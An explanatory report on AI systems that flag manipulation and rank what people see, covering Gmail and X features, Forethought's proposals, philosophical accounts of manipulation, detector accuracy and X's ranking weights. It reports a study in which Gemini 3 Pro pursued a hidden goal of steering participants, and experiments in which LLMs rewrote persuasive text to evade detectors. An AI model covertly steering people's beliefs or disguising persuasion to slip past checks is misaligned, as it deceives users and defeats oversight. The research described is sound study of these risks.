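# AI systems that flag manipulation and choose what people see: how they work, how their biases can take hold, and how to audit them

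## What are AI filters for manipulation and attention, and why do people want them?

An AI filter is an AI system that flags, annotates, reorders, removes or summarises information before a person sees it. Some filters guard against manipulation, which as a working definition means influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses. Others manage attention by separating what deserves reading now from what can wait. One product often does both, and these products increasingly read information using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read, classify and write language.

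A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a category, such as "misleading" or "urgent", usually with a probability. Ranking puts items in order of priority, usually by a numerical score. The operator is the company, public body or person that sets a filter's rules and can change them. The operator is often not the person whose reading is filtered.

People relied on selection long before LLMs because nobody can read everything that reaches them. Google says Gmail has 3 billion users and email volumes are at an "all-time high", according to a report by ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Social media feeds already select posts automatically, typically favouring whatever the platform's software predicts will produce engagement (clicks, replies, reposts and viewing time). *Design Sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI,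 traces this to advertising, since platforms earn more when people consume more. The resulting feeds match what users want in some sense, but often not what they would endorse on reflection. A new filter therefore usually works on a selection that someone else has already made for other reasons.

LLMs add to the pressure on readers by writing some of what they read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. It calls current models highly persuasive, partly because their output sounds coherent and authoritative even when it is false, and warns that there may be too much new material, arriving too fast, for individuals to verify. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) describes a threat to people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. People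 want LLMs as a defence because LLMs can also read at this scale. *Architecting Trust* describes "attention guardians" that screen out clickbait and irrelevant advertising, and systems that flag fallacies in political speech as it happens.

### Five strengths of intervention

Suppose a message arrives on a neighbourhood mailing list: "The council is closing our library TONIGHT. Every parent who cares has already signed. Sign before 6." In fact the council is voting that evening on whether to consult residents about shorter opening hours. The message is misleading and pushy, but one recipient, a parent who uses the library every week, would want the news it contains.

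Flagging is the weakest intervention. The filter marks the second sentence as social pressure, and the parent can still read the whole message and decide whether the mark is fair. But if the first sentence, which is false, has no mark, she can't tell whether the filter checked it and found nothing or never checked it.

A filter that annotates adds a note to the original, such as a line explaining that the agenda lists a consultation and not a closure, with a link to the agenda. She can still read the original and follow the link. But the note is also a claim, and she would have to research the matter herself to find out what relevant context it left out.

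If the filter reorders messages, this one drops to fortieth place, under delivery notices and a letter from the school. She can still scroll down to it, but nothing explains its position, and few people wonder why an item is fortieth. The vote is tonight, so if she doesn't reach the message until tomorrow, the effect is the same as if the filter had deleted it.

When a filter removes a message, the user can check that decision only if the operator keeps a list of removed items and she thinks to open it. Otherwise, she can't tell a wrongly removed message from one that was never sent.

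Finally, the filter might summarise the message, so that her morning digest has the single line "Library group seeks signatures on opening hours." She may well prefer this version, which is calm and roughly accurate. It is also the deepest intervention, because it replaces the sender's words with the filter's. The summary leaves out the deadline and the pressure to sign, so she doesn't learn that this sender uses pressure tactics. If the digest links to the original, she can check it, but doing so takes up the time that the summary saved her.

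The order isn't strict, since a summary with a link leaves more to check than a silent removal. The bigger difference is whether she can still see the text she needs to overrule the filter. She can if the filter adds a flag or a note, but if it reorders, removes or summarises the message, she has to suspect that there is something to find and then look for it.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

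Spam filters have removed email for decades. The newer products mostly reorder, summarise and annotate.

Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents AI Inbox as a feature that "filters out the clutter" and highlights to-dos. TechRepublic's *Gmail Enters the Gemini Era With AI-Powered Inbox Overhaul* reports that it prioritises mail using signals such as frequent contacts, saved contacts and relationships inferred from message content, and pushes less important updates into the background. Fast Company (2026) found that its summaries link to the emails behind them, so users can check what a summary covers. Mail that the feature has pushed into the background is harder to review. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the feature began to reach Workspace, Google's service for organisations, in October 2026, but only for English-speaking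 users in the US.

Summaries of long email threads reach many more people. Google (2026) announced in November that it was extending them to more Workspace users. According to the notice quoted in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026), the features go to all users aged 18 and over and "will be ON by default and can be disabled by the user". By contrast, users have to request a daily briefing from ChatGPT. OpenAI tried a daily digest that ChatGPT researched overnight, then decided to retire it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, users can instead schedule a briefing that draws on their past chats and on email signals such as bills and appointments.

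The main example of annotation is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers propose and rate short notes that add context to posts, and a note appears publicly only when raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by the programme's own team, reports that in June 2026 X's AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached public display. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), by the builder of a competing outside AI writer, points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

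Community Notes cover few posts. X's widest list of posts that a user had questioned, for instance by asking its chatbot Grok whether a post was true, averaged 24,389 posts a day that month. X displayed notes from its AI writer on roughly 130 posts a day, based on counts from Miller and colleagues. Many of the questioned posts presumably needed no note. But eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that a study of false claims about the US midterm elections found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of them. A missing note is therefore poor evidence that a post is sound.

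X is also testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). These tags only address a post's origin, and an AI-written post can be honest. None of these products marks manipulative phrasing sentence by sentence as people read, though some proposals would.

### Forethought's proposals and the argument from honesty

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is the overview of a series on how near-term AI could help people reason and coordinate. Two parts of it concern filters. The first, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), appeared in December 2025 and covers five tools for working out, as a society, what to trust:

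- Community notes for everything would extend X's approach across the web. AI systems would write the notes, and classifiers would predict which ones a broad mix of readers will find helpful.
- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether their factual claims matched primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
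- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems themselves for bias, flattery and manipulation, and publish the rankings.
- Provenance tracing would let a reader open up any claim and follow it back through its citations to the original data.

The January 2026 part covers tools that serve one person. Aligned recommender systems would choose content that users still endorse weeks later. Deep briefing would compile the considerations and trade-offs behind a decision and let the user expand each part. "Guardian angels" would watch a user's mail, chats and documents for signs that the user is about to make a mistake. Their response would range from nothing, to a subtle cue or gentle question, to an explicit warning. The other two tools sketched, a personal tutor and a reflective coach, would do less filtering.

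Cost affects which of these could run all the time. At late-2025 prices, Forethought estimated that a good AI-written note would cost one to ten cents per tweet, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting rhetoric for a single reader costs more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. Five LLM calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call (tokens are the word fragments by which companies price LLM use), add up to 3 million tokens an hour. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Even if prices fall a long way, a verdict that many readers share will cost each of them far less than a private one. That favours shared filters, which make the same mistakes for everyone who uses them.

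Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing how speakers behave, and less from helping individual readers. It compares two self-sustaining states of a society, by analogy with high and low corruption. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are essentially honest. People disapprove of dishonesty and often find it worthwhile to investigate when they suspect it, so speakers generally do better by being honest. Most information is therefore reliable, and most people can keep a fairly clear picture of events. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is common and unremarkable, so liars face no serious penalty and often benefit. This makes it hard for anyone to know what to trust. New technology can change these incentives, for example by making honesty easier to monitor, and Forethought thinks that at such moments it is unusually open which state a society will settle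 into.

Forethought gives no formula, but a simple one helps show what its argument requires. Let *g* be what a speaker gains by misleading people and *c* the damage to their reputation from a public flag. Let *p* be the chance that a misleading statement is flagged, and *q* the chance that an honest one is. Misleading people yields *g* − *pc* and honesty yields −*qc*, so honesty is the better policy when (*p* − *q*) × *c* > *g*. Suppose *g* is 1 and *c* is 5. A filter that flags 30% of misleading statements and 5% of honest ones makes honesty the better policy, since 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is more than 1. If it flags 15% of honest statements instead, the left side falls to 0.75 and misleading people becomes the better policy. A filter can therefore miss most misleading statements and still favor honesty, provided it rarely flags honest ones.

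Easier checking raises *p*, but in a low-honesty society *c* is close to zero because people don't much mind dishonesty, and then no rate of detection is high enough to deter it. Widespread flags might gradually make people mind, but this is a conjecture that Forethought doesn't test. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools. It also worries that scoring people's records would reward blandness or the deletion of old statements, so it suggests tracking who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims.

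### Adoption and the central trade-off

Forethought admits two obstacles to adoption. The tools are most valuable if they reach a lot of people, but "most people won't care enough to proactively seek ...". People will also use them only if they already have high trust in them, which Forethought thinks may be especially true of tools as close to the user as a guardian angel. This is somewhat circular, because a tool earns trust through a track record and needs users to build one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that trust and adoption feed each other, so a mediocre early tool could keep a position it doesn't deserve (trust lock-in).

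The suggested workarounds are to start with people who badly need the product, such as finance or law firms that fear costly errors; to serve experts who then inform everyone else; to market protection from manipulation as companies market antivirus software; or to build the filter into platforms people already use. The last approach can be effective, as with Gmail's summaries, which nobody had to seek out. But the platform then tends to become the filter's operator. Social media companies have advertising revenue to protect, and Forethought itself expects they might resist filters that draw attention away from engaging content.

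A filter helps most when users rely on it without checking, but that is also when its errors do the most harm. Suppose someone receives 200 items a day through a filter that misjudges 2% of them. Checking every item would catch all four daily errors but save no time, while checking none would save the most time but miss all four. If she checks ten items at random, she still misses about 3.8 errors a day but finds one roughly every five days. Over a few months, this gives her a fair idea of how accurate the filter is, which she wouldn't have if she never checked. Reliance may also weaken users' ability to check, a risk that Marchal and colleagues call cognitive deskilling.

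A more accurate filter improves these numbers, but it also gives people less reason to check it. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If the filter mostly buried messages from one side of a local dispute, the same user would find about six errors a month and would struggle to see the bias from so few. An auditor who could run thousands of test messages through the filter might find it in an afternoon.

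## How can a machine tell manipulation from fair persuasion?

A filter that flags manipulation needs a test for it, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. "Influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses" will do as a starting point, but it runs together several rival accounts that disagree about ordinary cases. Three such cases show where they part:

- A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung and a true statement about cancer.
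- A chart headed "Crime soars" has correct figures, but its vertical axis starts at 95, so a rise from 96 to 99 looks like a fourfold increase.
- A campaigner gives a speech that moves the audience to tears, for a cause that deserves their support.

### Four accounts and three cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main accounts. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The cigarette packet passes this test because smokers know that someone is trying to scare them and why. The speech passes too. The chart fails if readers don't notice the axis, even though the numbers are there for anyone who looks. This account has trouble with guilt trips, nagging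 and peer pressure, which happen in the open. "Every parent who cares has already signed", from the library message, hides very little, so a filter built on this account might let it through.

A second view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis, but almost nothing that a text filter will process. If it covers any influence other than rational argument, it also counts the packet and the speech as manipulation, which seems wrong. The view could exempt reasonable emotional appeals, but it would then need another test to identify them.

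Robert Noggle's 1996 account offers such a test by treating manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. By this test, the packet is fair if the fear is in proportion to the danger, and the speech is fair if the facts warrant the emotion. The chart is manipulative because it leaves a false impression. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but rejects it.

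Defining manipulation as trickery doesn't easily cover pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone tricks nobody, so some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. In his newer "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that pressure also leads people into a mistake, that of acting against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

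| Account | Frightening warning | Misleading chart | Moving speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Fair | Manipulative if readers miss the axis | Fair |
| Bypassing reason, read broadly | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Trickery | Fair if the fear fits the danger | Manipulative | Fair if the emotion fits the facts |
| Pressure | Fair | Fair | Fair unless it threatens those who don't join |

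### What a text can reveal

The trickery account gives the most sensible verdicts here, but much of the information needed to apply it isn't in the text. A filter can detect the chart's axis, a loaded word or an invented deadline, and it can look up the medical facts it needs to judge whether a warning exaggerates. Intent is harder to judge, and theorists of trickery disagree about whether the speaker must regard the induced belief or emotion as faulty, or whether it's enough that it is faulty. If the speaker's view matters, a designer whose software picked the axis by default hasn't manipulated anyone. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion also rule out appeals to emotions that the speaker doesn't share. By that standard, the same speech could be fair from one speaker and manipulative from another, and a filter couldn't distinguish the two cases from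 the transcript alone.

Defining manipulation without reference to intent has some appeal, especially since software now makes many of these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones increase use of a platform. It may settle on some that would plainly be manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody intended that. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, which disregards whether the method gives people any good reason to do what the influencer wants. But a filter can't observe negligence in a text any more than it can observe intent, so its descriptions of the text ("this axis starts at 95") are better supported than accusations against the author.

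Engineers mostly avoid the problem by listing visible signs. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, but they count eight cues in an AI model's replies, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards a position, and others read one-sided information cards.

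On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when it was instructed to use them, against 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two, even though one used cues more than three times as often. Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to manipulate someone wrongs them even if the attempt fails, which would justify flagging cues anyway. But the absence of cues doesn't mean that a text is less persuasive.

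### From a sentence to a flag

Forethought's sketch of rhetoric highlighting goes further than a list of cues, because it also checks sources. Suppose an opinion piece contains the sentence "Even the city's own study admits that bus lanes doubled accidents on Mill Road." The system would work through five steps:

1. It splits the text into explicit and implied claims. The explicit claim is that a city study found twice as many accidents. The sentence also implies that the lanes caused them, and that the city was reluctant to say so.
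2. It fetches the relevant passages of the study, along with other background. Say the study counted four accidents in the year before the lanes and eight in the year after, and warns that these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.
3. Classifiers look for particular kinds of problem. Here they might find a misrepresented source, an unsupported causal claim and a loaded word, "admits".
4. It rates how serious each problem is. "Admits" is trivial, but misrepresenting the study matters a great deal if the rest of the article depends on it.
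5. It chooses what to show, considering severity, how clear the flag would be and whether it would repeat earlier flags in the same piece. In this case it would probably mark the citation, quote the study's warning and leave "admits" alone.

Step 2 matters most in this example. The sentence looks fine without the study, and the figure is correct even with it. Most published tests of detectors cover only step 3, usually on the text alone, so they provide little evidence of how the whole system would perform. Errors can also accumulate across steps. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

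Forethought based its estimate of 3 million tokens for an hour's reading on this design, but suspects that five LLM calls per sentence is excessive. If a first call screened every sentence and passed only a tenth of them to the other four calls, the total would fall to 0.84 million tokens. However, the screen would tend to miss sentences like the one about Mill Road, whose fault shows up only in the source. Forethought would start where checking is more valuable, with peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists, or with writers who want to catch their own mistakes before publishing.

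A simpler version already exists. Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* presents Skeptik, a browser tool that uses LLMs to mark nine types of fallacy in news articles, each in its own colour. Clicking on a mark opens an explanation, then evidence and counterarguments, then a warning about similar arguments the reader may meet later. The wording is cautious ("This may be an example of…"). In a test on outlets rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, Skeptik marked more fallacies in the more biased sources. This is mildly encouraging, but a tool that merely reacted to a partisan tone would produce the same pattern, and the test can't show that any particular mark is right.

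### Judging the speaker's record

Reliability tracking avoids some of these difficulties by judging what a speaker has said over the years. Forethought's version would compile a database of someone's public statements, sample specific claims and date them, and have an LLM score each one. Users would see separate ratings for facts, predictions and promises, and could open each rating to see how it was scored. Patterns by topic may be more useful than the overall rating. They could show, for instance, that a minister is accurate on budgets but habitually overpromises on railways.

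Vague claims are a common problem, and Forethought suggests scoring them with a weighted average over their plausible interpretations. For "crime is out of control", a system might give a weight of 0.5 to "crime rose last year" (true), 0.3 to "crime is at a record high" (false) and 0.2 to "the police can't cope" (unclear, so half marks), for a score of 0.6. Swapping the first two weights would lower the score to 0.4. Someone has to choose the weights, and critics would have good reason to dispute them. For controversial subjects, Forethought proposes that users name the sources they trust, or that the system mark the subject as contested.

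Scores are also less precise when the sample is small. If 80 of 100 sampled claims hold up, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the system couldn't reliably rank this speaker above one who scores 75. With 1,000 claims, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Forethought thinks a meaningful record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, and that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. It also sees a risk of lawsuits, which it hopes a transparent method would reduce.

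A person's record of accuracy can provide some evidence of intent. Someone who repeats a false figure ten times after being corrected is probably not making an honest mistake. But this method can't assess new or anonymous accounts, and it measures only accuracy, which is just part of the problem. The maker of the crime chart could keep a perfect record, because every figure in the chart is correct.

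### How far people agree

Researchers were training programs to detect persuasion techniques before LLMs could do it. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) traces the main line of work to a 2019 collection of news articles in which annotators marked the exact fragments that used any of 18 techniques. SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams attempt the same language task, included persuasion detection in 2020, 2021 and 2023, by then in several languages. In 2024, Wang and colleagues published MentalManip, a dataset that extended this work to manipulation in conversations.

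The labels in such datasets are people's judgements, so it matters how much people agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. People can agree very well on the broad question of whether a news article is propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 and 0.85 on 200 articles.

Agreement usually falls when the question becomes more specific. In *ProBel* (2026), annotators marked the passages that used any of 23 propaganda techniques. Their agreement with the final labels was only 0.54 in English and 0.55 in Arabic, on a related scale. Some of this disagreement is harmless, as when one person marks "corrupt, lying elites" and another only "lying elites". *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), which adds 3,922 marked passages to a set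 of Indian news articles, notes that such small differences in boundaries lower the score. But annotators disagree even when they have no boundaries to draw. For *CLAIM* (2025), they chose among 11 manipulative techniques in courtroom dialogues, and their agreement was 0.41. The researchers then tried to keep only dialogues on which a majority agreed, which is a sensible way to get clean labels but makes the test easier than real life.

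Some techniques are also much harder to detect than others. In *When Agents Persuade*, a trained detector matched human judgements fairly well on loaded language (0.70 to 0.75) and badly on "doubt", meaning attacks on someone's credibility (0.03 to 0.37). The researchers dropped doubt from their analysis. The gap makes sense because loaded language is visible in the wording itself, while questioning someone's credibility may be fair if that person isn't credible.

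### How well LLMs do

LLMs can now label persuasion strategies about as consistently as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two members of the research team labelled 100 items and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1 agreed with one of them at 0.57 and with the other at 0.74. A second model, GLM-5.2, relabelled the full set and agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.82. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the two models seem to agree with each other more than the two people did. If so, when a second model agrees with a flag, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may share the same misconception.

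Agreeing with people about which strategies a text uses is easier than catching a writer who wants to avoid detection. Modzelewski and colleagues gave four LLMs short English texts, half of them persuasive, and asked which ones were persuasive. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of persuasive items that the model catches). Scores on human-written texts ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. These are poor results, because a program that flags everything gets 0.67 on such a sample, and none of the four models clearly beat that on arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

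The researchers then had LLMs rewrite the persuasive texts. Detection became easier when the LLMs were told to intensify the persuasion. When they were told to make it subtler and harder to detect, scores fell by 20% on average, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news texts fell from 0.74 to 0.40. The subtle versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. All four detectors are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would presumably score higher. But writers would still have an incentive to disguise persuasion, because a filter that reacts to heated language favours anyone who uses an LLM to tone it down and penalises people who are sincerely angry.

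Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, ran a test closer to real use. They collected 1.26 million posts, mostly in German and mostly from the weeks before Germany's election of February 2025. They had an LLM check each post for storylines typical of foreign influence campaigns and told it not to flag ordinary criticism of the government. One person then judged 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without seeing the model's verdicts. Measured against that person's judgments, the model's precision was 0.66 and its recall was 0.92.

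The recall figure is too high because unflagged posts make up a much larger share of the full collection than of the sample. The figure implies that the rater found about six manipulative posts among the 100 unflagged ones in the sample. If the model flags a tenth of all posts, a proportion the paper mentions in passing, then out of every 1,000 posts it flags 100, 66 of them correctly, and misses about 54 manipulative posts among the other 900. Recall would then be roughly 55%. This estimate is rough because it depends on six posts, and because the researchers had replaced the most ambiguous posts in the sample with clearer ones.

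A model can wrongly flag a post because it misses the writer's intent. In one case, a user had written that they would vote for a politician only if the platform included "#Remigration", a slogan for sending migrants back. The model's explanation linked the slogan to a threat to identity, a theme of known campaigns. The rater accepted this reasoning but thought the post could simply be one citizen's opinion. Across all cases, the rater found the model's explanations coherent 95.5% of the time, but the rater's and model's verdicts matched only about 80% of the time. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a flag is right. Schneider and colleagues expect a later step, which groups similar posts and discards those that don't fit a group, to remove most false flags. But people who sincerely share a slogan also write similar posts, so that step may keep errors like this one, which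 may affect one political camp more than another.

The most accurate detector here works on the narrower problem of product listings that sellers write mainly to persuade the AI systems that rank products, rather than the shoppers. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, use an LLM to score each listing for five persuasive devices, such as stacked endorsements, false urgency and attacks on named competitors. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance. Across 1,152 manipulated texts, the system caught 90% of one type and 96% of another, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so a seller can appeal.

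Much of this success comes from the setting, which is product listings. An ordinary listing for a hose describes the hose, so a listing that argues stands out. On general web pages, where honest writers argue too, the system caught only 50% and 77%. It also misses texts that rise in the ranking without arguing. This matters for personal filters, because any filter that reads and ranks text gives authors a reason to write for it.

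### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that looks accurate can produce mostly wrong flags if manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It correctly flags 45 manipulative posts and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 45 out of 140, or 32%.

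| Manipulative posts per 1,000 | Share caught | False-flag rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Catching every manipulative post barely raises precision, while cutting the false-flag rate to 1% raises it to 83%, so developers should mostly work on reducing false flags. But the same detector's precision drops back to 31% for someone who reads only five manipulative posts in every 1,000. A filter that works well on political posts in an election week may therefore be wrong about most of what it flags in a family's email.

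Tests on balanced samples don't show how often a detector's flags would be wrong when manipulation is rare. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.75 on a half-and-half sample, about as good as the better results of Modzelewski and colleagues, wrongly flags 25% of honest texts. If 50 of 1,000 posts were manipulative, only about 14% of its flags would be correct. Even the 1.2% false-positive rate reported by Yu and colleagues is too high if only one listing in 100 is manipulated, since slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong.

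The same effect shows up in real data. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), GPT-4o labelled the rhetorical strategies in 300 sentences, and the researchers compared its labels with the majority view of 9 to 11 people. The two agreed 92% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed 88% of the time, because the answer was usually "no". When GPT-4o answered "yes", it was right about two times in three. For stories and metaphors, which were very rare, agreement was 98%, but only one in five of GPT-4o's "yes" answers was right.

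An operator can lower the false-flag rate by flagging only when the model is very confident, though the model will then miss more manipulation. But if careful readers disagree about one honest post in 20, the labels aren't reliable enough for a test to distinguish a false-flag rate of 1% from one of 4%. Misquoted studies and cropped axes are easier to label reliably, since anyone can compare the claim with its source. If a filter flagged only errors of this kind, its operator could measure its accuracy fairly well. In the library message, such a filter would correct "The council is closing our library" and probably leave "Every parent who cares has already signed" unmarked.

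## How does a filter decide what matters to its user?

Detecting manipulation doesn't settle what someone should read first. The library message contains a false sentence, but the parent who uses the library would still want it near the top of her inbox, because the vote is that evening. To put it there, a filter has to estimate what matters to her. Most ranking filters do this by predicting how she will react to each item and adding up the predictions:

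score = Σₖ (weightₖ × predicted probability of outcome *k*)

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes how recommender systems, the software that picks content for people, usually score an item. They estimate the probability of each outcome, such as a click, a reply or a complaint, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. The weight sets how much that outcome counts, and a negative weight pushes the item down. Some terms needn't concern the user, such as the chance that a post breaks the platform's rules. The probabilities mostly come from data about past behaviour, but the operator chooses the weights.

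### How X ranks posts

X's "For You" feed is a useful example because X, unlike most large platforms, has published its formula. The first release, in January 2026, left out the weights (PPC Land, 2026), but X added them in August.

In the description that X (2026) published with the code, the system starts by collecting recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also looks for posts by strangers: it turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then fetches the posts that match best. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A model that X adapted from the LLM Grok then reads the user's history and predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from this process, but people still choose the weights. These are the main ones from August,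 as reported by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

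X's code multiplies the report weight by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports it has already received. The report weight (234) is 468 times the like weight (0.5), but on average the chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Many people concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day.

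Suppose post A is the library message as someone might write it on X, and post B calmly explains the consultation and links to the agenda. A viewer has a 10% chance of liking either one. She has a 12% chance of replying to A, perhaps to say that it's wrong, and a 5% chance of replying to B. An angry reply adds as much to a post's score as a grateful one, so if we count only likes and replies, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.30.

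The negative weights can correct this. If she has a 1% chance of tapping "not interested" on A and a 0.1% chance on B, A falls to 0.22 and B leads with 0.26. Twitter's 2023 formula also weighted negative feedback heavily, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a welcome way for users to improve their feeds. But Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use such controls. Someone who argues with a post instead of tapping the button raises the predicted chance that she'll reply to similar posts.

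According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that X's feed put engagement above all else, and X drives engagement by getting users to fight in the replies. The feed also showed more ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction) to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that are still unclear.

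The model scores each post without reference to the others, so the formula alone could fill a feed with ten versions of one story. X therefore adjusts the list afterwards, using numbers that people also had to choose. It lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and moves similar posts apart.

The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, Mick lists four increases in the "not interested" penalty after August, from 43.2 to 55.72. The penalty still fell relative to the weight of a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708 in the same period. One "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and about 79 after the changes. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so a change to a single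 weight can easily mislead.

Mick also found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies don't count towards such a post's rank, although Mick couldn't confirm that this part was live. This connects detection with ranking neatly, since it removes the reward for the tactic but leaves the post visible. However, an honest author whose post is flagged by mistake can lose readers without anyone seeing a mark on the post.

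In October, Elon Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a post is probably better evidence of interest than replying to it, but people also finish things they later wish they had skipped.

### Asking people later

Forethought's aligned recommender would rank items by later endorsement, which is a user's judgement, made after some time, that an item was worth seeing. Users would have to go back and rate what they saw, and Forethought suggests asking them a few days afterwards. The system would combine these ratings with other evidence, such as what naturally attracts the user, which items led to more worthwhile reading, which led to an hour that felt empty, and when the user would rather have gone for a walk. Using several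 kinds of evidence makes it harder for the system to do well by exploiting the flaws of any one kind.

Return to the two library posts. A has a 12% chance of a reply and, say, a 20% chance of later endorsement, while B has a 5% chance of a reply and a 60% chance of endorsement. Let the score have only these two terms, with weights that sum to one, and let *w* be the weight on endorsement:

- A scores 0.12 × (1 − *w*) + 0.20 × *w*
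- B scores 0.05 × (1 − *w*) + 0.60 × *w*

B leads when 0.40 × *w* is greater than 0.07 × (1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is above 0.07 / 0.47, or about 15%.

| Weight on endorsement | Score of A | Score of B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.120 | 0.050 | A |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.105 | A |
| 20% | 0.136 | 0.160 | B |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.325 | B |

The user sees the alarming post first at a weight of 10% and the calm one first at 20%, even though the predictions about her are the same. The operator can estimate from data how likely she is to reply, but not how many replies one endorsement is worth. Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgement, even if the operator treats it as tuning.

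Platforms typically choose weights through A/B tests, in which they give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The company still makes a value judgement when it decides which results to compare, because a company that compares time spent on the app will choose different weights from one that compares how people feel about their week.

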